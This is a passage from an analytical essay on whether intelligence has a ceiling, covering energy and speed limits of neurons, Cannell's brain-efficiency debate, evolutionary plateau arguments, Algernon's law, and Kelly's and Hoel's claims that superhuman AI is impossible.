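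Engineers can also change materials. Fox quotes the biologist Heinrich Reichert, who points out that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution will replace the neuron, but it doesn't make the neuron the best possible component.

The biologist Gerhard Roth offers a different argument for a limit. The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but he says their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often a very good one. But all these circuits are made of neurons, so their similarity is at most evidence that the arrangement is good for neurons. The arrangement may also be a local optimum that evolution reaches easily from many starting points.

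The difference between a limit on neurons and a limit on matter is clearest for speed. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, and axons are not remotely close:

| Signal | Speed (metres per second) | Time to travel 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Unmyelinated axon | about 1 | 100 milliseconds |
| Typical myelinated axon | about 10 | 10 milliseconds |
| Fastest axons | about 100 | 1 millisecond |
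| Electrical wire | about 150 million | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Light in a vacuum | 300 million | 0.3 nanoseconds |

Light travels three million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons. A brain whose signals travelled at the speed of light would not automatically be three million times as fast, because each signal would still take roughly 2 milliseconds to cross a synapse, far longer than it would take to cross the brain.

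### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Physics also limits how little energy some computations need. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whether it was a zero or a one. This reduces two possible states to one, and by the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must become more disordered to make up for it. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

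A brain that uses 20 watts has 20 joules to spend each second. If it spent all of them on erasing bits at the minimum energy, it could erase:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

For comparison, Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, which gives about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. The energy available for each event would in principle be enough to erase about 70 million bits.

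A synaptic event does more than erase one bit, because synapses have different strengths and so in effect multiply the signals they receive. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at no more than 16 bit erasures. If each synaptic event counts as one such multiplication, the brain still uses about four million times the minimum energy. Some of this energy keeps the cells alive, and the estimates of synaptic activity are rough, but neither is likely to explain a difference that large.

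No practical machine could reach the bound, however, because it would have to erase bits infinitely slowly, and faster erasure releases more heat. A stored bit also needs enough energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping it, and ordinary circuits lose all of this energy as heat whenever the bit changes. They lose more by sending signals along wires.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so 7 × 10²¹ is a limit on erasures per second and not on every kind of operation. A computer could in theory avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, which is called reversible computing. Nobody has built a useful large-scale reversible computer.

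### Is the brain near a practical limit?

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best a conventional computer could do with the same energy, and that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is the wrong limit to compare it with. By "conventional" he means any machine that discards the energy of its signals after use, as brains and present-day computers do.

He starts from the energy a reliable bit needs, which is about one electronvolt. This is roughly 50 times the Landauer energy of about 0.02 electronvolts, at which a bit is wrong almost half the time. He then treats a wire as a chain of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses one electronvolt for every bit that passes. By this calculation, all the signals in the brain's wiring need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

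Cannell makes a similar estimate for synapses. A synapse represents a number by how many ions flow, and random variation in that flow limits its precision. To match the precision of an 8-bit number, a synapse needs about 100,000 ions. This comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain, so the total minimum could be as high as 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual energy use to be about 10 watts, which would put it within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

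Cannell sees the brain's low speed as part of the same efficient design. A brain that worked a thousand times as fast would use about a thousand times as much power, so a machine limited to 10 watts must trade speed against memory size. He argues that a learner does better with more memory, because it has a lifetime of experience to store. The brain also seems to waste few steps. People can recognise a complex image in 0.1 to 1 second, and each step of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so the task takes between ten and a hundred steps.

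This is a much better argument than a simple comparison with today's machines, because it explains why several of the brain's apparent weaknesses could result from a small energy budget. But its "minimum" energies depend on engineering assumptions. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenges three of them:

- A reliable bit must hold more than the Landauer energy, but a machine doesn't have to lose all of that energy when it erases the bit. It could recover most of it.
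- Multiplication doesn't have to depend on counting ions. Cannell's method needs about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is below 0.32.
- Moving information has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell replied that his limits apply only to conventional computers, and agreed that he should always say "limits for conventional computation". Light could carry signals with less loss, but its wavelength is too long for the connections inside a chip, and superconducting wires seem impractical. He expects that reversible computers could eventually use less energy than the brain. The two sides therefore disagree less about the physics than the titles of their posts suggest.

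The estimate for wiring may be wrong even for conventional machines. Cannell's formula gives a minimum of 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) to send a bit one millimetre. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that ordinary network cables carry 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below the formula's minimum. A network cable is far thicker than an axon, so this doesn't show that the brain could do as well in the same space. But Cannell's formula doesn't include thickness, so it cannot be a general law.

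Other people sometimes drop the qualification about conventional computers. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a small prize for checking the argument, describes Cannell as claiming that the brain is at "a fundamental physical frontier". But he defends a limit on one broad class of machines with a 10-watt budget. That class is wider than brains made of neurons but much narrower than all possible arrangements of matter. Even by Cannell's own figures, a machine in this class might do several times as much per joule as the brain.

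### Using more energy

Suppose that Cannell is right, and nothing practical can do more with a joule than the brain. This would still not limit how much a machine could do in total, because:

operations per second = operations per joule × watts

A machine with a tenth of the brain's efficiency, using a thousand times its power, would perform 100 times as many operations per second. A commenter on the reply to Cannell put the brain's power use at 12 watts. The commenter noted that this depends on how much food our ancestors could find, so a machine can escape the limit by using more power. A commenter on Cannell's own post argued that birds may fly further than aeroplanes on each calorie, but a plane with plenty of fuel gets from New York to London much sooner.

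Extra power produces extra heat, which Cannell treats as a serious obstacle. He calculates that a brain working a million times as fast would use about 10 megawatts and become hotter than the surface of the sun. But his calculation includes only heat lost by radiation, and in a real brain, blood carries heat away. One commenter calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts as it warmed from 0°C to 100°C. Such a system couldn't run inside a skull, but a machine could be larger than a skull.

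More power might support a larger memory, or many copies of the same system working at once, rather than faster thought. Either could help with some problems much more than others.

### Why a limit on operations is not a limit on intelligence

The number of operations a problem needs depends on the method. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a billion might have to check every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, they can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 30 checks. Searching this way saves more energy than any plausible improvement in the energy efficiency of neurons would.

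Cannell's main analysis covers the brain's physical components, the size and depth of its circuits and how much it learns from data. He explicitly leaves out how good the brain's learned methods are for tasks such as discovering new physics. When critics pressed him, he said his case for the efficiency of the brain's "software" was softer and less quantitative.

Brains may also be unable to use some good methods because neurons are slow. At 10 milliseconds per step, a method that needed 1,000 steps in a row to recognise an image would take a brain about 10 seconds. Even if the method needed far fewer operations in total, evolution would hardly have favoured it in an animal that had to notice predators, but a faster machine could use it.

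Differences between people support the same conclusion, since two brains that use nearly the same amount of energy can differ a great deal in the problems they solve. A commenter on Cannell's post gave the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than most people with a brain that presumably used about as much energy. Cannell doubts that such people are evidence of a brain that is orders of magnitude more productive, and some of the difference may come from education and interests.

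Physical limits do matter for problems that require a huge number of operations. Suppose a 20-watt machine tries to find a secret key by testing every possibility, and erases only one bit per attempt. At Landauer's bound, it could test about 2 × 10²⁹ keys in a year, enough for a key of about 97 bits. With a thousand times the power, the key could be only about 10 bits longer. More energy brings sharply diminishing returns on problems like this, and a more intelligent solver would look for a way to avoid testing every key.

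### Could intelligence itself have a maximum?

Another argument for a ceiling depends on the definition of intelligence, not on operations or energy. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can handle harder unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and less experience. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, any further improvement is marginal.

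A guessing game shows why such a ratio can have a maximum. Suppose someone must find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. The best strategy halves the possibilities each time and never needs more than 10 questions. No strategy can guarantee success with nine, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. A more intelligent player, however large or fast their brain, cannot beat someone who already uses the best strategy.

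Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but calls the rest of the post mostly wrong. One problem is that the existence of a maximum doesn't show how close humans are to it. People differ widely in how quickly they learn the same material, even when they start with similar knowledge. The slower learners cannot all be near the maximum, so most people probably have room to improve.

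An improvement that looks marginal can also have large effects. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps of reasoning, with no chance to correct a mistake. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about one such problem in 38,000, while someone who is right 99% of the time will solve more than one in three.

Finally, Chollet's ratio leaves out much of what determines which problems a system can solve. Two learners could be equally good at turning experience into skill, while one had a hundred times as much memory, worked a thousand times as fast and had read every book in a large library. They would be equally intelligent by Chollet's definition, but that one could solve far more problems. If intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of problems, a cap on learning efficiency limits only one part of it.

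## Can we infer from evolution that humans are near a limit?

Limits on neurons and energy leave a wide range for how intelligent a brain could be. The history of human evolution might narrow that range. If natural selection made our ancestors more intelligent for millions of years and then stopped doing so, perhaps there was little left to gain. The inference runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured greater intelligence in our ancestors.
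2. Selection had enough time and inherited variation to produce any large improvement that was possible.
3. The growth of intelligence stopped.
4. Therefore, little further improvement was possible.

The evidence for the third premise is that brain volume stopped growing about 300,000 years ago, but intelligence could have kept rising in a skull of the same size. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that only a lack of possible improvements could have stopped the growth.

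This unstated premise is the weakest part of the argument, because selection can stop enlarging brains when further growth would still raise ability. To take invented numbers, suppose another 100 cc of brain would reduce a person's offspring by 2%. If each 1% of extra ability adds 1% more offspring, growth stops when another 100 cc would raise ability by only 2%. If it adds only 0.1% more, growth stops when another 100 cc would still raise ability by 20%. Both cases would leave the same plateau in the fossil record, so we can't tell from the plateau whether larger brains had almost stopped being more intelligent or greater intelligence had almost stopped helping people to have children.

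### Similar circuits in distant lineages

Convergent evolution provides an argument for a limit that doesn't depend on the human plateau. *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence* (Roth, 2015) lists groups of animals that evolved high intelligence independently, including some insects, octopuses, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. High intelligence always goes with brain regions that combine information from several senses, such as the cortex in primates and the mushroom bodies in insects. Fox takes the similar circuits Roth sees in bees, octopuses, crows and mammals as a sign that the design may have little room left for improvement. A single lineage might be stuck at a poor local optimum, but it would be more surprising if many lineages with different starting points were all stuck at the same one.

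Recent work strengthens the case that birds and mammals evolved similar brain circuits separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that part of the bird brain contains circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that this part of the bird brain and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

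Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies that followed individual cell types through development. Fernando García-Moreno's team compared chickens, mice and geckos. The adult circuits were very similar, but they had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. A second team found that birds and mammals build these circuits from different kinds of neurons. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, concludes that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent vertebrate brain.

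Some of the similarity comes from shared ancestry. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. *Cephalopod Brains* raises the possibility that even the learning centres of octopuses and vertebrates have a very old common origin. Features inherited from a common ancestor are not evidence that evolution found the same good solution twice.

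Researchers also disagree about how similar the circuits are. Tosches calls invertebrates "a wild west", and according to Quanta Magazine, the octopus's cognitive structures resemble ours only in being made of neurons. Roth seems to be comparing the circuits in less detail. The octopus's learning centres contain many small neurons, parallel fibres and circuits that loop between lobes, but whether that counts as the same arrangement depends partly on how "same" is defined.

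Even if Roth is right, the maturity of the brain's basic circuits doesn't show that humans are near the limit of intelligence. In his account, honeybees and humans share these circuits, yet humans can solve vastly more problems, so the same arrangement can evidently support very different levels of intelligence.

Birds are also a reason to doubt that mammals use brain tissue as well as possible. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. No one knows whether a brain built like a bird's would keep this advantage if it weighed as much as ours.

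Convergent evolution can even suggest a false limit on intelligence. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* describes how capuchin monkeys, elephants, whales and some birds independently evolved mental and social abilities much like those of apes, despite having fundamentally different brains. Someone who knew about these animals but not humans might have concluded that no brain made of neurons could be much more intelligent than an ape's.

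### Did strong selection run into diminishing returns?

The human brain's rapid growth makes the later plateau in its size look significant. If powerful selection tripled the brain's size and then got no further, something powerful presumably stopped it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the rapid growth also suggests that the genetic control of brain size is fairly simple, which supports the premise that selection had enough variation to work with.

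But the selection may not have been powerful. The same chapter cites an estimate that the selection differential on brain weight, which measures how far the animals that reproduce differ from the average, was just 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene. Brains grew from 500 to 1,450 cc over two million years, or about 80,000 generations, which is only about 0.012 cc per generation. Growth was not steady, so selection was probably stronger at some times than others. Still, if it was usually this weak, a slightly greater danger from large heads at birth or a slightly smaller benefit from intelligence could have cancelled it.

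The plateau is therefore reasonable evidence of diminishing returns in offspring. It is much weaker evidence of diminishing returns in ability.

### Algernon's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) made a related argument about particular improvements to the brain, proposing in *Algernon's Law* that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes a mouse and a man much more intelligent.

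Yudkowsky reasoned that if one mutation could make people much more intelligent without any drawback, it would probably have spread already. If it hasn't spread, it probably has a drawback. Gwern's *The Algernon Argument* (2010) applies this idea to drugs and supplements for improving thinking. If a small change in brain chemistry improved thinking without a drawback, our bodies could have evolved to make the change themselves.

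In some animals, better learning or memory comes with drawbacks. Fruit flies bred to learn better live shorter lives, and "Doogie" mice, which scientists genetically engineered to have better memories, are more sensitive to pain.

The law's reliability depends on what "simple" means. Suppose 10,000 people are born in each generation, and a specific change to one letter of DNA occurs once in every 100 million copies. Those 10,000 people carry 20,000 copies of the letter, so the mutation would appear about once every 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while only a few people carry them. So a specific mutation could easily have failed to spread since brains stopped growing. The law is much more convincing for an improvement that any of several hundred mutations could produce.

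Yudkowsky called the law a tool, "not a physical law like the lightspeed limit", and expected people to find ways around it. They might combine changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another, or accept being worse at some things to be exceptional at another. In a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution*, he gave a weaker version in which a simple enhancement is only "probably" a disadvantage.

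The wide variation in human intelligence is a possible objection to the law, because we might expect selection to have made everyone as intelligent as the most intelligent people. One explanation, discussed in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), is that new harmful mutations keep appearing and selection removes them only slowly. People would then differ in intelligence partly because they carry different sets of slightly harmful mutations. A random mutation can easily lower intelligence but is unlikely to raise it. We could therefore learn little from wide variation about how hard it is to make the most intelligent people more intelligent. However, the post raises the concern that this explanation leaves too much unexplained.

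If harmful mutations do explain much of the variation in intelligence, most people are less intelligent than the present human design allows. Correcting many small defects at once could raise intelligence without any new kind of neuron or circuit. Selection cannot remove all of these defects, however long it acts, because new mutations keep adding more.

### A ceiling at human level?

*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 essay by Miles in the magazine Philosophy Now, argues that evolution can never produce anything more intelligent than humans. It builds on *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few profound changes in how living things pass on information, ending with human language.

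Miles describes two ceilings on intelligence. The first applies to animals without language. More intelligent primates are better at cheating one another, so they can cooperate only in small groups, and this instability keeps intelligence low. Humans got past this ceiling because complex brains and shared ideas let them cooperate in enormous groups. But culture now holds these groups together, so in Miles's view natural selection no longer affects how intelligent people are. The second ceiling is therefore the level humans had reached when culture took over. He concludes that any intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100.

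Miles attributes this view to Maynard Smith but quotes no passage from the book that sets a ceiling at human level. The dates are also a problem for the argument. Brains stopped growing about 300,000 years ago, but farming, which made settled groups of thousands possible, began about 12,000 years ago. If large groups ended selection for intelligence, they did so long after brains stopped growing.

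Culture also doesn't generally end natural selection. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of dairy farming, which made the ability to digest milk useful to adults. Selection has spread this ability over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and about 35% of adults now have it. Culture could similarly raise or lower the reproductive benefit of intelligence. As long as inherited differences in intelligence affect how many children people have, selection can act on them.

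If Miles is right that selection stopped, however, human intelligence would have levelled off because greater intelligence no longer led to more offspring, not because it was impossible. This would explain why evolution might never go beyond human intelligence, but it would undermine the inference from the plateau to a design ceiling. Miles himself describes humans as the smartest beings the universe can produce "naturally".

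### Three ways to improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the inference into a test for proposed improvements to the human body: if a change would be so beneficial, why haven't we already evolved it? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

One reason to doubt that evolution has brought humans near a limit is that the trade-offs have changed. A child whose brain grew for slightly longer might become more intelligent but would need more food and mature later. This was much more dangerous for hunter-gatherers than it is for people with plentiful food and modern medicine. The trade-off may have changed for mental effort too. Even a short period of hard thinking lowers blood glucose by about 5%, and raising blood glucose can improve performance on demanding tasks. Our ancestors may have needed to save this energy, but most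 people today could easily eat enough to use more.

Some drawbacks remain, however. Stimulants let people sleep less, but plentiful food is not enough to make this safe, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists do not fully understand its other functions.

Another possible answer is that people want things that selection does not favour. Someone might want to be much better at mathematics even if this meant having fewer children. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs tend to have fewer children in many modern societies, though this doesn't show that intelligence is the cause. They also advise caution when nobody can explain how an improvement would reduce fitness, because the hidden drawback might be a serious illness.

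These two answers are objections to the unstated premise that the growth could have stopped only if no improvements were possible. The remaining answer is an objection to the premise that selection could have found every large improvement. Selection can't reach some changes, such as silicon chips, and there may be others within ordinary genetics.

Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder, may illustrate a way to raise intelligence that selection cannot achieve. People develop the disease if they inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant. They seem to be unusually common in occupations associated with high IQ, which is indirect evidence that the variant improves cognition. The evidence is weak, because people with a chronic illness might choose desk jobs for other reasons. But if one copy does raise intelligence without causing the disease, the ideal would be for everyone to have exactly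 one. Genetic screening could achieve this, but selection cannot, because on average a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none.

A commenter in *The Limits of Intelligence*, a forum discussion of Fox's article, suggested that disease limits human intelligence more than the design of neurons does. If so, better medicine might raise the level of intelligence that maximizes reproductive success, without any change to how neurons work.

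### Would the same argument have worked for a chimpanzee?

Another commenter's question about Fox's limits is a good test of the whole inference: "Why wouldn't all these same reasons apply to a chimp?"

From the same premises, an observer two million years ago would have concluded that little further improvement was possible, just before the hominin brain tripled in size. Hominin brains had been no larger than about 500 cc for well over a million years, which is longer than the present human plateau. Selection had been acting on primate brains for tens of millions of years. Axons were already slow, ion channels were already noisy, and brain tissue already used a lot of energy.

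Despite this one failure, the inference may still be useful for predicting what usually evolves. Most species do not go on to triple their brain size, and chimpanzees still haven't. But the inference doesn't show what is possible, since a relative of the chimpanzee, with a broadly similar body, evolved a much larger brain once its way of life had changed.

The defender might also say that humans are closer to a ceiling than apes were. Under Hofman's estimated limit of 3,500 cc, for example, a 400 cc chimpanzee brain could grow almost ninefold, but a human brain only about 2.6-fold. That could be true, but the evidence for it would come from the anatomical calculation. The plateau would add very little, because apes had a plateau too.

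### Are we barely intelligent enough for civilisation?

The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* argues that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to create a technological civilisation. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees, but only about 5 million more to produce human brains, with only minor changes in structure. Farming then began about 12,000 years ago. If a less intelligent species could have built a civilisation, it would have done so earlier, and its members would now be asking this question instead of us. It would be a strange coincidence if this minimum were also the maximum that physics allows.

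The argument is right that evolution has had little time since farming began. At the average rate of past growth, 12,000 years would have added only about 6 cc to the human brain. But Technically Exists also suggests that intelligence was probably still rising when civilisation began. The fossil record barely supports this, because brain volume had already been flat for about 300,000 years.

The argument also assumes that civilisation follows soon after a species becomes intelligent enough. *Homo sapiens* existed for almost 300,000 years before farming. Intelligence may have crossed a threshold at the end of that period without any growth in the brain. But farming also began at about the same time as the warm, stable climate of the Holocene, so people may have been intelligent enough long before, and lacked only the right climate, population size or accumulated knowledge. In that case, humans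 could be well above the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires.

Being near the minimum also does not rule out being near the design ceiling. A species might evolve until its kind of brain could not improve any further, and only then slowly gather enough knowledge to start farming. Species whose design ceiling was too low would never build a civilisation, so their members would never ask whether they were near a limit.

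The argument is more persuasive about the physical limit. The minimum intelligence needed to grow crops and build cities has no obvious connection with the maximum that physics allows, so it would be surprising if the two were nearly equal. This is true regardless of exactly how far humans are above the minimum.

### Does intelligence pay in evolution?

The first premise, that selection favoured intelligence, seems safe for our ancestors, because a brain that uses so much energy is unlikely to have tripled in size without some benefit. In some models, though, that benefit need not be intelligence itself. It is less clear that selection usually favours intelligence. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), Klotz argues that general intelligence has not proved its worth over evolutionary time.

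Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. In studies of mass extinctions, survival depended on traits such as a small body and a varied diet, and did not obviously depend on intelligence. Klotz cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are more likely to go extinct because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Humans have also invented several ways to destroy themselves, such as nuclear weapons.

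The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because they are a whole group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is only one. Mammals as a group have lasted far longer than the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. The record of mass extinctions is also a poor test of human-level intelligence, because no species alive at the time had it. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to prevent an asteroid impact.

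Klotz cites a study in which birds with larger brains were less likely to die in a given period, even though large-brained mammal species are more likely to go extinct. Natural selection within a species depends on which individuals leave more offspring, so it can favour larger brains even if they eventually endanger the species. Klotz's evidence therefore does not show that selection failed to favour intelligence in our ancestors.

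Human-level intelligence may also be rare because it seldom increases fitness on balance, even if many lineages could evolve it, or because lineages that move towards it tend to die out. Either way, few lineages would have evolved very intelligent brains, so the fact that no brain has surpassed ours would be weak evidence that none could.

### What is an optimum evidence for?

If human intelligence is at an evolutionary optimum, we can infer the most about changes that selection has had a good chance to act on. Suppose many common mutations could produce a change that needs no extra food and has no effect on health or fertility. Our ancestors would probably have carried it many times. If it made them much more intelligent and this helped them have children, it should be widespread by now. So there are probably few such improvements left that would work under the conditions our ancestors faced.

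We can infer much less from selection about changes that have drawbacks. Selection might have eliminated a large gain in intelligence just because children would have needed two more years to grow up. We can infer almost nothing about changes that work only in combination. Suppose that an improvement needs 20 rare gene variants, that each is present in one person in 100, and that people inherit them independently. The chance that a given person has all 20 is one in 10⁴⁰, so nobody has ever had them all. If the variants are useless or harmful separately, selection could not have accumulated them one at a time, but a genetic engineer who knew which ones to combine could put them together.

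Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the evolutionary optimality challenge for assuming that evolution produces better designs than it does. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution would only make their test stricter, so people would reject some good improvements but could be more confident in those that passed. In the argument for a limit, however, the same mistake makes humans seem closer to the maximum than they are. If most traits do not even reach a local optimum, easy improvements to the brain may be more common than Algernon's law suggests.

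## Do these limits apply to artificial intelligence?

Machines have no offspring, so no fitness optimum limits their intelligence, and they have no axons or ion channels. Anyone who expects machines to stop near the human level therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on biology. The BT engineers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick thought humans were close to the best that neurons can do, but they expected silicon to overtake the brain. However, in 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel each argued that what we know about evolved minds also counts against superintelligent machines.

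### Could humans already be at the maximum?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), Kelly notes that speed, temperature, space and time are all finite as far as science knows, and infers that reasoning is finite too. He asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and what evidence there is that the limit is above human intelligence.

Intelligence could have a finite limit that is still very far above the human level. As a commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out, machines can travel much faster than people even though nothing can travel faster than light. Kelly offers no measurement that puts the limit near the human level. Without any evidence about where the limit is, the human level would be just one guess among many.

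Kelly spends most of his essay defending a different claim, that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which most people can't do, but few would call it smarter than us overall. Kelly expects AI to exceed people in many kinds of thinking, though he doubts that any one system will do everything better. He compares this to the machines of the past 200 years, which as a class outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. So even Kelly doesn't think that humans are at the maximum for every kind of thinking. His list of minds that might be superior to ours in some way begins with one just like ours that answers faster.

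It may also matter little whether we call such a machine "smarter". Kaura's *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to both writers, argues that a system better than people at predicting and influencing the world would be just as important if we called its thinking "different" instead. Kelly suggests that only brain-like tissue can produce human-like thought at a practical speed. Kaura replies that even if this is true, a machine can solve problems without thinking like a human. Another reply, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, though not imminently.

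### Hoel's superorganism

Hoel goes further than Kelly, arguing that a superintelligence can be defined but not built. He makes this argument in an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, which he first published in July 2017 and has since updated.

Hoel asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal that survives almost anything) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution has never produced such a creature, and he thinks this is because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in others. He expects that adapting a brain or a network to some problems likewise makes it worse at others, so specialists outcompete generalists.

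This comparison sets too high a standard. Hoel doubts that any one system could perform all functions perfectly, but a superintelligence only has to be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As the same commenter on the essay observed, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems without being perfect at any of them. There may well be a frontier beyond which every improvement in one skill worsens another, but humans could be far short of it.

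The superorganism also seems less absurd if it can use tools. Kaura points out that humans are much less hardy than tardigrades, but we could clear a square kilometre of land of tardigrades if we wanted to, and they could not clear it of us. Most adaptations suit an animal to one environment, while intelligence lets it change the environment or build equipment for a new one.

### What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

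Hoel supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the central result, which he helped prove: if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on cases they have not yet seen.

For example, suppose there are three balls in a row, each black or white, and someone who has seen the first two must guess the colour of the third. If all eight possible rows are equally likely, the third ball is black half of the time, whatever the first two were. So the rules "guess the same colour as the second ball" and "guess the other colour" are each right 50% of the time.

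If all-black and all-white rows each turn up 40% of the time, and the other six rows share the remaining 20%, the first rule is now right 87% of the time and the second only 13%. If mixed rows were common, the second rule could do better. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) makes the general point that for every situation in which a method does well, there is an inverse situation in which it does badly. Wolpert concludes that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets.

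Almost all possible problems are noise, so the average over them is a strange basis for predictions about real machines. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the pattern in a string of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A shorter program means more pattern. Of all possible strings of a given length, fewer than one in 10²⁹ have a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself. A learner who met a random selection of all possible problems would therefore find almost nothing to learn. In contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried far more than random labels would allow.

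The theorems also apply to brains. Averaged over every possible problem, a human learner does no better than a lizard or random guessing. But humans do better on the problems that occur in the world, so the theorems can't rule out a machine that does better than humans. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly objects that the theorems, taken at face value, would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience.

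Even the definition of intelligence Hoel uses avoids the problem. He takes the definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who add up an agent's performance on all possible problems but give simple problems more weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that with this kind of weighting, some methods do better than others on average. But the methods it proves to be good at all structured problems are impractical, because a computer could only approach their answers given unlimited time.

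*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains a version of the theorem that does not depend on averaging over tasks. For every learner, there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Hoel and Kelly are therefore right that no machine will ever be the best at everything. But a machine could still beat humans at every task people care about, even if it failed at one designed to defeat it.

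Wolpert also warns that showing some problems are more likely than others does not show which method suits them. Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on new data, but proving that this works requires some assumption about the world. Hoel's critics therefore need evidence that a single system can suit many kinds of real problems.

Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, then trained computer-vision networks on them. The networks still learned, although the tables had no spatial structure. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences, even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues note that general-purpose networks have gradually replaced programs specialised for a single task, which is the opposite of what would follow from Hoel's argument.

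Hoel says he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" rather than directly on the theorem, because the theorem ignores how likely each problem is. His evidence for the principle was that programs that did well at some computer games did badly at others, which was a reasonable description of AI in 2017. In an update, he accepts that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. He now has to explain why trade-offs would let a machine match people at all tasks but not far surpass them, and he doesn't estimate where the trade-offs become severe.

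### Are human trade-offs a result of biology?

Kaura agrees with the sceptics that intelligence can't be infinite, that improvement may not be exponential, and that silicon may be an inefficient way to copy a human brain in every detail. But Kaura attributes most of our mental trade-offs to the way evolution built us. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which we wouldn't expect if, for example, better attention had to mean worse memory.

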